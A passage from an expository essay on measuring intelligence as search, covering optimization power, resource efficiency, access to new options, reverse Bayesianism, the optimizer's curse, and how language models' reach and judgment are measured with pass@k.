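Optimization power depends on the space in a similar way. An agent that picks the 1,000-point entry in the original catalogue scores 9.97 bits. If the maker adds 1,000 worthless entries, the same pick is the best of 2,000 and scores 10.97 bits. If the maker instead adds 1,000 entries worth 501 to 1,500 points, 502 of the 2,000 entries are worth at least 1,000 points, and the same pick scores 1.99 bits.

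Wolpert and Tumer's share is 1 in the original catalogue, still 1 after the worthless entries are added, and 0.75 after the valuable ones are added. Worthless entries do raise shares below 1. For example, the share for a 500-point pick rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

The fall to 1.99 bits may be fair, if the agent could have obtained one of the better new entries. The rise to 10.97 bits is harder to defend, because anyone can add worthless options to a problem by describing it more broadly. A driver's options could include crashing into each lamp post along the way, but avoiding them all is no evidence of skill. Most of the Corolla's bits come from worthless options too, since nearly all the other arrangements of its atoms are useless and no engineer considered them. It would score far fewer bits if it were compared only with other working cars.

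One remedy is to weight each outcome by how likely it would be without the agent. Outcomes that would practically never happen then add almost nothing to the baseline, however many there are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) examines whether optimisation could have a standard measure of this sort, as information has had since Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, presents "negative evidence" on whether this approach is fruitful.

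The sequel also discusses an idea from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. It starts with the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent does nothing, which the agent changes by acting. The amount of optimisation is the smallest change that would have led to an equally good result on average. If someone searches a whole house for a key that was hanging by the door, they get credit only for the short walk to the door, because *Optimisation Measures* counts the rest as "wasted motion".

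Working out what would happen without the agent is hard. Suppose a friend drives a passenger to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns but fully expects to arrive, because the friend is trying to get there. If the baseline is what the passenger expects, the friend gets no credit for arriving. So the baseline has to leave out the friend's intentions but keep the car and the streets. As a comment on *Optimisation Measures* points out, one has to know where the agent is before leaving it out. The method can therefore only check something already suspected of being an agent.

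*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a related quantity, the degree to which a system's behaviour is directed at a goal. The measure works for a known goal or for a class of possible goals. Using a class eases Hanson's worry about preferences because the observer doesn't have to guess a single goal beforehand, though somebody still has to choose the class.

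### Dividing by the resources used

A commenter on *Optimization* noted that if a measure leaves out effort, the best searcher is usually one that checks everything. Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, which makes intelligence "efficient optimization". He therefore calls natural selection stupid by human standards because it used vastly more time and material than human engineers do, even though people can't yet build a butterfly.

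The problem with dividing the bits by the number of entries opened is that it rates an agent that takes the first catalogue entry it sees as more than three times as intelligent as one that compares ten. Opening one random entry yields about 1.4 bits on average, while the best of ten random entries yields about 4.2 bits, or 0.42 per entry opened.

Hanson objected that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He proposed using a *production function*, which is what economists call a rule that gives the output for any combination of inputs. A simple example is the catalogue formula for the average result of n random openings, in which the 11th opening adds about 7.6 points and the 101st only about 0.1.

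Yudkowsky conceded much of this in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), where he called the division "handwaving". He imagined one mind that got 40 bits from a trillion operations and another that got 80 bits from two trillion. Both got 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed.

A comparison with blind search supports him. A blind searcher that tests one option per operation needs about 2^40, or 1.1 trillion, operations to find a 40-bit result, which is hardly more than the first mind used. For an 80-bit result it needs about 1.2 × 10^24, some 600 billion times as many as the second mind used. The first mind therefore has a K of about 0 and the second a K of almost 12.

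However, a rare result can be easy to produce. A commenter called Toby compared two tasks: writing 10 million binary digits that are all the same, and writing 10 million that form a music file that sounds nice. The first task has only two solutions, so it scores 9,999,999 bits. The second has vastly more solutions and scores fewer bits, but it is much harder for a programmer. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once, and that it would be the harder of the two for a searcher that tried sequences at random and learned only whether each was right or wrong. He is right about that searcher, but this means that bits measure how hard a problem is for a blind search, which may be very different from how hard it is for anyone else.

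Yudkowsky also doubted that production functions would solve the problem. Adding up different resources requires a common unit. Economists use market prices, but somebody has to set those prices, and they don't help in judging how intelligent a whole economy is. If a mind values one unit of memory as highly as two units of processing, an observer can't tell whether memory is really worth twice as much or whether the mind uses its processing badly.

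He thought he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. An agent that averages 980 points from ten openings ranks above one that averages 910 from ten. But an agent that averages 980 from ten openings ranks neither above nor below one that averages 991 from a hundred. So there can be several agents that no other agent ranks above, and no single best one.

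### Search efficiency in language models

Many language models, which are programs trained to continue text, write out their reasoning before they answer. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used this reasoning to measure how nine models search. It gave them problems from the board game Go in which the player has to save or kill a group of stones. Another language model then converted the reasoning into a tree showing which first moves each model had considered and how far it had followed them. In a check on 300 problems, human experts agreed with this conversion 93 to 98% of the time.

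The score for search efficiency, SearchE, runs from 0 to 100:

SearchE = 100 × (0.5 × (1 − W) + 0.3 × F + 0.2 × (1 − R))

W is the share of the search that went to wrong moves, F reflects whether the correct move came up first, and R is higher the later it came up. If W is 0.6, F is 0 and R is 0.5, the score is 30.

In one version of the test, the models chose among four candidate moves, and in the other they chose from the whole board. With four candidates, the experimenters had already done most of the filtering. Kimi K2.5 found 52% of the easy answers with four candidates and 27.8% on the whole board, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80% to 65%. Part of the drop is due to luck, because a random guess among four moves is right a quarter of the time.

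Bai and colleagues also tested two Go programs. One tries out continuations without guidance, and the other, KataGo, uses a trained neural network to guide its search. These are some of the results for hard problems on the whole board:

| System | Correct answers | SearchE |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 43.0% | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0% | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.2% | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.4% | 10.4 |
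| Unguided search | 1.0% | 13.4 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that SearchE follows accuracy more closely than a measure based on the length of the reasoning does. Some of that agreement is built in, because a model that considers the correct move first is more likely to answer with it. The agreement is still poor on these hard problems. Unguided search had a higher SearchE than eight of the nine language models but solved fewer problems than any of them.

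The measure based on length, called token efficiency, has the same defect as dividing by resources. If A is the percentage of correct answers and T is the length of the reasoning in thousands of *tokens* (word fragments), token efficiency is 100 × A / (A + T). On the hard problems with four candidates, the model GLM-4.6V scored 91.7, although it answered only 28.8% of them correctly. A model that guessed without writing any reasoning would score 100.

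A language model's written reasoning may not show everything that led to its answer, and the Gemini models gave only summaries of theirs. KataGo's results are firmer evidence that better search is possible on these problems, because KataGo and the unguided program were each allowed 200 trials per problem.

### Skill in a fixed space

A common objection in AI research is that skill in a fixed search space is not intelligence, and this objection would apply even to a perfect score on Go problems. An engineer could write a program with a rule for each problem, and the program would only repeat what the engineer had worked out. A program can also gain skill from practice by copying the moves that worked in the most similar past positions.

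In 2019, a program built by OpenAI beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When the public could play against it, within days people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. Its record against top players had shown a lot of skill, but little ability to handle unfamiliar play.

According to this objection, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills. A fair test would use problems that neither the system nor its makers had seen, and would account for each system's prior knowledge and practice. None of the measures above does this. They start from a given space and don't account for how the agent became good at searching it.

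The objection is strong against anyone who treats a single score as the agent's intelligence. It matters less if the aim is only to judge one choice, since a passenger mainly wants the driver to find a good route, however the driver learned it. Testing agents on new problems doesn't remove the dependence on a chosen space, because somebody still has to decide which problems to include and how much weight to give each.

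## Gaining access to new options

When engineers built Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904, some people considered imported coal a workable alternative. Comparing these two options, however carefully, could not have revealed a third, such as solar panels. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use the case to show how much a decision can depend on possibilities that nobody has in mind. The Icelanders also missed one of the best reasons to prefer hydropower, because hardly anyone then knew that burning coal could warm the planet.

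An option is *accessible* if the agent can both represent it and carry it out. Representing an option takes more than the ability to understand it when somebody explains it. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson count a person as *aware* of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering evidence or reflecting further. By this standard, a traveller who has momentarily forgotten about the ferry is as unaware of it as one who has never heard of ferries. The two differ in what it would take to make them aware, but neither can choose the ferry until they are aware of it.

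### Three ways an option can be out of reach

Suppose a driver wants to cross a city that has a river running through it. An option may be inaccessible for any of these reasons:

- The agent has never conceived of it. It hasn't occurred to the driver that she could park at a station and take the train.
- The agent cannot carry it out. The driver knows that a boat would take her straight across, but she has no boat.
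- The agent cannot express it in its present description of the problem. A navigation program that describes every trip as a list of streets has no way to represent a trip that is partly by train, and running it on a faster computer won't help.

The driver already has the concepts of a station and a train and only has to combine them. The program needs a new kind of entry before it can consider any train. Physicists of the 1880s were in a similar position with curved space. Many cases fall in between, and Steele and Stefánsson think the line between a lapse of attention and a missing concept is far from sharp.

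Whether we describe access to a new option as a gain in intelligence, knowledge or power depends less on the kind of obstacle removed than on who removed it and how. Buying a boat makes the driver more powerful but no more intelligent, though inventing the boat could be a sign of intelligence. If a neighbour tells her about the train, she gains knowledge. If she thinks of the train herself, most people would credit her intelligence. They would probably also credit the intelligence of a program that noticed the limits of street lists and began to include railway lines, but if its programmers added the railway lines, the programmers would get the credit.

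### Exploring a space and transforming it

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, drew a related distinction in her 1990 book on creativity between exploring a conceptual space and transforming it. A *conceptual space* is the range of ideas that a style of thinking allows, such as the tunes one can write in a major key. *Exploring* the space means finding new ideas that obey its rules, as a composer does by writing a new tune in C major. *Transforming* it means changing a rule to allow ideas that the old rules excluded, as Arnold Schoenberg did when he gave up the home key.

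Exploring can produce real novelty among the options that the agent could already express, because no one has thought of most of the tunes that the rules allow. Transforming gives the agent access to options that it couldn't express before.

Whether someone has explored a space of options or added new ones to it depends on how one states the rules. Schoenberg broke the rules of music if they require a piece to be in some key. But if they allow any sequence of notes, his pieces were possible from the start, and he only explored a neglected part of the space. Listeners at the time would have found the first version of the rules more natural, which is some reason to prefer it, but that is a fact about the listeners rather than about the space of possible pieces.

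*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) began to formalize Boden's ideas so that people could compare creative systems in detail. In this framework, one can model a transformation as a search one level up. In music, for example, the ordinary search looks through tunes, and the higher one looks through sets of rules for making tunes. Similarly, a navigation program could try several kinds of map and keep the kind that yields the fastest trips. But the higher search also uses a fixed definition of a map. To change that definition, the program would need a third level, and so on.

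### What to believe when a new possibility comes to mind

An agent that thinks of something new has to fit it in with what it already believes. Bayes' rule, the usual method for updating beliefs, doesn't cover this. It rules out possibilities as evidence comes in, so the set of possibilities can shrink but never grow. It also can't raise a probability that was zero.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) develop a theory for growing sets of possibilities, which they build from acts and outcomes. A *state* specifies which outcome each act would have, so c outcomes and a acts give c^a states. Two acts that can each lead to outcome x or y give 2^2 = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third act, there are 2^3 = 8 states, because each old state splits in two according to the new act's outcome. If it instead discovers a third outcome, z, there are 3^2 = 9 states, which are the old four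 and five more in which at least one act leads to z.

Karni and Vierø illustrate both kinds of discovery with historical examples. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, was a new act with familiar outcomes, since people had long known about electricity and explosions. Columbus could foresee sinking, turning back or reaching India, but reaching an unknown continent was a new outcome. A third kind of discovery links a known act to a known outcome. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but had not thought it possible that one led to the other.

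Their rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, is that a discovery should not change how likely the old possibilities are relative to one another. If A and B are two old possibilities that exclude each other, P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P+ its probability afterwards, then

P(A) ÷ P(B) = P+(A) ÷ P+(B)

One can apply the rule to an example from Steele and Stefánsson. In the 1920s, Australians considered releasing a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Suppose a conservationist assigns a probability of 0.75 to the moth eating the cactus and 0.25 to the moth ignoring it. She then realizes that the moth might eat native plants instead, and assigns this a probability of 0.2. The other two possibilities must share the remaining 0.8 in their old ratio of three to one, so their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.2. The rule doesn't determine what probability she should assign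 to the new possibility.

The discovery may also change which option is best. Suppose she values getting rid of the cactus at 100 points, a moth that ignores it at 0, the loss of native plants at −300, and digging up the cactus by hand at 40. Before the discovery, releasing the moth was worth 0.75 × 100 = 75 points on average, so she preferred it to digging. Now it is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.2 × 300 = 0, so she should dig. (The Australians released the moth, and it wiped out the cactus.) Her preferences between gambles with known odds haven't changed, and Karni and Vierø assume that they never do in such cases. Widening access can therefore reorder the existing options as well as add new ones.

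The main objection to the rule is that a new idea can be evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. The affair now looks less likely relative to ordinary friendship, although the rule says that the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same. In a second example, physicists who heard of special relativity changed their views about whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, a question they could already ask before they knew of the theory.

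A defender of the rule can reply that the man first thought of the party, which left the ratio unchanged, and then reconsidered his evidence, which changed it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happened in between to explain the second step. They seem to be right, since he made no new observation and the idea alone was enough to change his mind. The rule is still sensible when the discovery has no bearing on the old comparison. For example, a tenant who realises that her landlord might sell the flat has no reason to revise her opinion about whether the new neighbours will be noisy. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since generalised the theory so that a discovery can rule out some old states altogether.

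The theory applies once someone has thought of a new option, but it doesn't explain how they came to think of it. Steele and Stefánsson also deal mostly with new states and outcomes rather than new options. For the search account, the theory describes how an agent should extend its rankings when its search space grows, which the agent must do well to benefit from the growth.

### Relaxing a constraint

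In the nine-dot puzzle, people try to join nine dots arranged in a square by drawing four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most people fail because they assume the lines must stay inside the square, where joining the dots takes five lines. This restriction isn't in the instructions, and someone who drops it can solve the puzzle by extending the same kind of lines beyond the square.

In Chis-Ciure and Levin's terms, the solver has relaxed a constraint without adding an operator. They treat constraints as a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a state and an operator that the agent may not use in it. The agent can therefore gain options by learning a new operator or by removing a pair from the list, and they argue that removing a pair sometimes gains more.

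Chis-Ciure and Levin draw part of their evidence from flatworms. When researchers cut a worm in three, the middle piece normally grows one head and one tail. If they first alter the pattern of voltages across the worm's tissue, the piece grows a head at each end, and it does so again in later rounds of cutting. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the voltage pattern as a constraint on which body shapes the cells can reach. On their account, altering the pattern lets the cells build a body they could not build before, though they still divide, move and specialise in the same way.

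The experiment supports the claim that relaxing a constraint can open up new outcomes. It gives weaker support to the comparison with operators, because Chis-Ciure and Levin compare relaxing constraints with duplicating moves the organism already has. A second copy of a move makes the organism more robust but adds no options, so almost any other change would do better. The worms also did not relax the constraint themselves. A second head is also a failure under one of the evaluation functions the paper suggests, which measures how closely a worm matches the normal body shape.

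The comparison also depends on how the problem is described. When a driver buys a helicopter, we can say that she gains an operator for flying, or that she always had the operator and the purchase relaxes the many constraints that forbade it in every state. She can make exactly the same trips either way, so the claim that relaxing constraints opens more options than adding operators may be true under one description and false under another.

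### Options beyond human concepts

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably have options that no human could have thought of, and that human concepts would describe those options poorly at best. He can't give an example, because any option he could describe would be one that a human had thought of.

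Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, a fungus attacks the colonies, and the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could have explained the farms to them afterwards.

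The stories vividly show what it would be like to lack the necessary concepts. People may not lack them in the same way, since they have language and can add to their concepts. Curved space, for example, was once beyond everyone and is now in textbooks. Conitzer thinks there is no basis for confidence that humans could eventually learn to understand anything that matters. He mentions quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century of work. But physicists can calculate with the theory and build lasers without an intuitive grasp of it. They can represent and carry out options that they can't picture, whereas no ant does this with an antifungal. Conitzer's argument makes it reasonable to suspect that some options are permanently beyond human concepts, but it can't establish how many there are or how good they would be.

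### Was the larger space there all along?

Widening access can be seen as more search. The train journey was possible before the driver thought of it, so on this view she found it by searching a larger space than before. An essay posted on an online forum in 2026 argues from this that intelligence has a general limit, because a search returns only answers that already exist.

The reply is easiest to defend for things that can be written down. An alphabet of 50 letters and signs allows 50^1000, or about 10^1,699, texts that are 1,000 characters long. At least one of them is a decent description of a telephone, and it was in that set long before anyone thought of the telephone. In this sense, every inventor who writes down an invention has selected it from a space that was already complete.

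Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends a similar view about belief. She imagines someone who has never heard of short stories and thinks that a wrapped book they have received may be a novel or a collection of poems. According to de Canson, this person's beliefs must also cover a *catch-all*, the possibility that the book is something else. Suppose the novel gets a probability of 0.5, the poems 0.3 and the catch-all 0.2. On learning about short stories, the person splits the catch-all, perhaps into 0.15 for short stories and 0.05 for the remainder. The total is still 1, because the person has only drawn a distinction within a possibility that their beliefs already covered.

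Steele and Stefánsson reject the catch-all as a general model. To understand "everything else", an agent would need some idea of "everything" from which to subtract the possibilities it can name, and they don't see how it could have one. They add that a set of all possibilities may not be coherent. Other critics say that there is no principled way to decide how likely a catch-all is. De Canson answers that sometimes there is. If the person who gave the book loves experimental literature, "something else" is likely. Physicists who know how many successful theories turned out to be false may reasonably expect the same of their own. Possibilities with names are also not always easier to judge. A layperson who hears that two theories of physics compete understands those theories no better than "neither of the two".

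De Canson's argument about probability is the stronger one, but an agent needs more than a probability to search a space. A catch-all can justify looking for new options without helping the agent choose among them. Suppose the last pages of the catalogue are glued together. The agent may have good reason to think they list something valuable, and so to spend time prising them apart. Karni and Vierø (2014) model agents like this, who value outcomes they can't yet describe. Until the pages are open, though, the agent can't pick an entry from them or say which of two entries is better.

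The agent could instead draw from the larger space at random. To search a space that it can't represent as a whole, it must be able to generate the candidates and recognise a good one. Ashby's homeostat showed that a source of candidates and a test can be enough, even if the searcher doesn't understand what it is looking for. But a searcher can find only what its source can produce, and none of the homeostat's settings would have added a fifth box. An agent that prints random texts could produce a description of the telephone, but it couldn't test that description unless it understood the text well enough to build what it describes.

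The larger space also needs a boundary, and it isn't clear where to put one. Suppose that some set contained every possible option. For each group of options in the set, there would seem to be a further option of writing a list of exactly that group's members. But a set always has more groups than members (three options form eight groups, counting the empty one), and the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that this also holds for infinite sets. The set would therefore have to contain more options than it does. We can avoid the contradiction by excluding infinite lists, which no real agent can write, or by limiting texts to, say, 1,000 characters. But then the boundary comes from the agent's limits or from whoever chose the number 1,000, and not from the idea of a possible option itself.

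If gaining access to new options is search in a larger space, the search definition of intelligence covers invention as well as choice. But its measures give very little information in a space that large. If only one of the 10^1,699 texts adequately describes the telephone, writing it scores about 5,644 bits of optimization power, the same as writing the single best description of a paper clip at that length.

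If gaining access to new options is not a form of search, the definition leaves out part of intelligence. An agent could search street maps perfectly and still be less intelligent than one that would have thought of taking the train. The definition would then also need to include the ability to find better spaces to search, which has no obvious unit of measurement.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing points of view. Steele and Stefánsson remark that a catch-all can represent how a wiser person sees an agent's reasoning, even if the agent has no such thing in mind. Somebody who knows about the train can describe the driver's discovery as a search through all possible trips by car or rail. The driver could not have used this description to discover the train, because it already includes the train. So the reduction can be used to judge results, but it doesn't explain how an agent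 comes by a new option. Even to judge results, the observer has to decide how large the space should be. A driver who takes the fastest streets has made the best choice among car trips, but perhaps a poor one among all trips.

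## How judgment and access together determine quality

An agent can end up with less than the best because it has no access to the best option, because it discards the best option it has, or because it chooses badly from what remains. Suppose the catalogue of 1,000 entries is only part of a wider one, whose best entry is worth 1,500 points. The agent that kept 50 entries and picked one worth 940 now falls short by 560 points:

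1,500 − 940 = (1,500 − 1,000) + (1,000 − 990) + (990 − 940) = 500 + 10 + 50

It lost 500 points through lack of access, on top of the 10 it lost in filtering and the 50 it lost in selection.

Anyone who has the old catalogue and the agent's list of 50 can work out the 10 and the 50. The loss from lack of access is undefined until someone specifies how far the wider catalogue extends. If it reaches 3,000 points rather than 1,500, the loss is 2,000. People often define the wider space by comparison with another agent. For example, a driver loses 20 minutes compared with a neighbour who takes the train.

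Lack of access can easily reduce quality more than bad judgment does. Suppose the wider catalogue adds 1,000 entries worth 501 to 1,500 points. A random pick from the new entries averages 1,000.5 points, slightly more than a perfect pick from the old catalogue. Similarly, a mediocre doctor with antibiotics cures more infections than a brilliant doctor did in 1900.

However, new options can hurt a poor judge. If the 1,000 extra entries are worthless, a random pick from all 2,000 averages about 250 points instead of 500.5. An agent that always recognises the best entry loses nothing, because it can ignore the additions.

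*Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) splits the performance of a system of many programs in a related way. Its equation combines how highly each program's choice ranks by its own goal, how well that rank matches the rank by the system's goal, and how good the overall result is when the ranks are high. The last part is necessary because a system can get stuck, like the two petrol stations that would both earn more if they raised their prices together. Only the two together can reach that result, so what counts as accessible depends partly on whom one treats as the agent.

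### Accuracy times reach

Most agents can't read an option's worth directly and have to estimate it. Suppose the worth of the options follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the agent picks the option with the highest estimate. Let r be the correlation between the estimates and the true worth, so that r = 1 means perfect judgment and r = 0 means that the estimates are useless. If the estimates are also normally distributed, then

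expected worth of the pick = r × expected maximum of n draws

Here n is the number of options, and the expected maximum is how good the best of n options is on average. Both sides are in standard deviations above the average option.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove this in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* by splitting each option's worth into r times its estimate and a remainder unrelated to the estimate. The agent chooses by the estimates alone, so the chosen option's remainder is zero on average, and its average worth is r times the average highest of n estimates.

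| Number of options | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

An agent that chooses from a thousand options with r = 0.5 gets, on average, a result 1.62 standard deviations above the mean, while an agent that judges ten options perfectly gets 1.54. If the options average 500 points with a standard deviation of 100, the first agent gets 662 points and the second gets 654. Having more options can therefore make up for poor judgment, but an agent with r = 0.5 needs nearly 600 options to match a perfect judge with ten.

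Since the formula multiplies accuracy by reach, an improvement in one adds more to quality when the other is high. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.15 standard deviations with ten options and 0.32 with a thousand. Going from ten options to a thousand adds 1.70 for a perfect judge, 0.85 at r = 0.5 and nothing at r = 0. So neither judgment nor access always matters more.

For very large n, the expected maximum grows like √(2 ln n), so an agent with accuracy r needs about n^(1/r²) options to match a perfect judge with n. At r = 0.5 this gives n⁴, or 10,000 options to match a perfect judge with 10, but the actual number is 600. Reddy M and Karmakar warn that this approximation can overstate the number of options needed by a factor of up to 24 when n is small.

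The formula also assumes that new options resemble the old ones and that the agent judges them equally well. Either assumption can fail when an agent widens its access. The new options may be better on average, as in the wider catalogue, and then even a random pick improves. They may also be harder to judge. An employer who starts recruiting abroad may go from ten applicants to a thousand but find the new applicants' qualifications difficult to interpret. If her r drops from 0.5 to 0.2, her average hire falls from 0.77 to 0.65.

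### What another option is worth

How much an agent gains from more options depends on how worth is distributed among them, especially in the *tail*, where the few best options are. The table assumes an agent with perfect judgment and shows the average worth of the best of n options under three distributions.

| Number of options | Uniform, 0 to 1 | Normal, in standard deviations | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
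| 10 | 0.909 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 3.85 | 177 |

If worth is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n options averages n/(n + 1). The original catalogue is like this, so an agent that has seen a hundred options has almost nothing left to gain. With a normal distribution there is always more to gain, but each tenfold increase in the number of options adds less than the last.

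In the heavy-tailed case, every option is worth at least 1, and the share worth more than x is 1/x². One option in a hundred is worth more than 10, and one in ten thousand more than 100. The value of the best of n options grows roughly as 1.77 × √n, so having a hundred times as many options makes the best one about ten times as good. Ideas for new companies may be more like this than like the catalogue, since a few turn out to be worth thousands of times as much as a typical one.

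An agent will have trouble telling which case it is in. The distributions differ most in their rarest options, and an agent that has examined only fifty options will probably not have seen any of those. It may stop searching because the last thirty brought no improvement, even though the next thousand include a better one.

### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate usually gets less than it expected, even if its estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of three options that are all worth zero. If the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85. The agent therefore expects 0.85 on average but gets zero.

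The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best of the three options 73% of the time but overrates its pick by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best option 98% of the time and overrates its pick by 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) fixed.

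More options make the curse worse. The highest estimate averages 2.04 for thirty worthless options and 3.24 for a thousand. Suppose the earlier agent, with a thousand options that average 500 points, makes estimates that are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 173 (r = 0.5). Its highest estimate averages 1,148 points, but the option it picks is worth only 662 on average. The agent would therefore turn down a guaranteed 900 points.

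The agent should correct each estimate by combining it with what it knows about such options in general, which moves the estimate towards the average. In this example, the unreliable estimates should move three quarters of the way towards the average, which turns 1,148 into 662. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction doesn't change their order, so the agent picks the same option but expects less from it.

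The correction does change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the average option is worth 500. A familiar option's estimate of 640 should move a tenth of the way back to that average, to 626, and an unfamiliar option's estimate of 700 should move three quarters of the way, to 550. An agent that doesn't make the correction picks the unfamiliar option and does worse on average. If such an agent widens its access, it will tend to favour the options it understands least. But the correction requires knowing the average, and an agent that has just discovered a new kind of option may not know it.

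Large, rare errors can even make choosing from more options worse than choosing from fewer. Suppose the printer of the original catalogue misprints the scores of ten random entries as 9,999. An agent that reads ten entries rarely sees a misprint, and its picks have an average true score of about 870. An agent that reads all 1,000 always picks a misprint, so its average is 500.5.

Reddy M and Karmakar produced a similar decline with short computer programs. Each task had a hidden program of four simple arithmetic steps, and a candidate program's score was the share of eight examples it got right. One judge ran the candidates, while the other only looked at which steps they contained. A single random candidate scored 0.08 on average. With 2,048 candidates, the judge that ran them picked programs that scored 0.83. The superficial judge's picks improved up to about 512 candidates and then got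 worse, falling to 0.10 at 2,048. When Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the test with a far larger set of possible programs, the superficial judge's results levelled off but did not fall.

These tests also show that r can be a poor guide when the distribution isn't normal. In the larger test, a judge with an r of about 0.5 achieved 0.32 of what a perfect judge would have. Language models that judged solutions to ordinary programming exercises had an r of 0.12 but achieved 0.74. This can happen because r measures accuracy across all the options, while picking well only requires recognising the best ones.

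### Finding an answer and recognising it

Researchers can measure access and judgment separately in language models, because a model can attempt the same problem thousands of times and a checker can determine which attempts were right. The standard measure of access is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that picked perfectly from its k attempts would get this score.

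Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a small model attempt 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. With 100 attempts, at least one was right for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.4%. They then used common methods to select a single answer, such as taking the most frequent one or letting another model score the attempts. The best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. We can split the shortfall from a perfect score in the same way as for the catalogue:

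| Attempts | No attempt was right | A right attempt was not chosen | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.1 points | 42.4 points | 59.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 57.0 points | 58.6 points |

Making a hundred times as many attempts almost eliminated the loss from lack of access, but it increased the loss from selection by nearly as much. Some of the 98.4% is probably luck, since a wrong argument can end in the right number.

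Extra attempts are much more useful when a program can check the answers. Brown and colleagues gave a model a set of bugs in real software, where existing tests show whether a fix works. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

To compare judges fairly, one has to give them the same attempts. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, did this with 100 tasks that require typing commands into a computer. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each task 32 times, and three models then chose among its attempts:

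| Who chose among the 32 attempts | Tasks solved | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 42.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 28% |
| Tmax-9B, another small model | 55.4% | 31% |
| GLM-5.2, a much stronger model | 64.6% | 53% |
| Perfect pick | 85.0% | 100% |

On one task from a harder set, only one of Qwen's 32 attempts worked, but Qwen judged 31 of them successful. GLM-5.2 identified the one that worked.

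The small models were closer to GLM-5.2 in reach than in judgment. When each model worked on its own, GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% of the 100 tasks at the first attempt and Tmax-9B solved 55.1%. With 32 attempts per task, GLM-5.2 solved 92% at least once and Tmax-9B solved 84%. Tmax-9B's 32 attempts include a right answer more often than GLM-5.2's first attempt is right, but that helps only if someone can pick it out. The models judged written records of the attempts and couldn't run tests, so they might have judged better if they could.

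Better judgment alone can make a large difference. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports results on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. When only some of a model's 32 attempts at a puzzle were right, taking the most frequent answer failed 24.7% of the time, while a specially trained judge failed 3.1% of the time with the same attempts. Countdown is a favourable case because simple arithmetic shows whether an answer is right.

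*The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that recognising a good answer isn't always easier for language models than producing one. One earlier study found that recognition had no advantage on a set of factual questions, and another documented cases where models produced answers better than they judged them. People often assume that recognition is easier, as when someone can't recall a name but knows it on hearing it.

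Judgment can also create access. In most of these experiments the judge only ranks finished attempts, so the final answer can't be better than the best of them. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) proposes using the judge's assessment to write better attempts. Similarly, an editor who can say exactly what is wrong with a draft gives the author criticism they can use to write something that wasn't among the existing drafts.

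### Whether training widens a model's reach

Much recent training of language models uses *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. Afterwards, models usually solve more problems on the first try, but researchers disagree about whether they can also solve problems that were previously out of reach.

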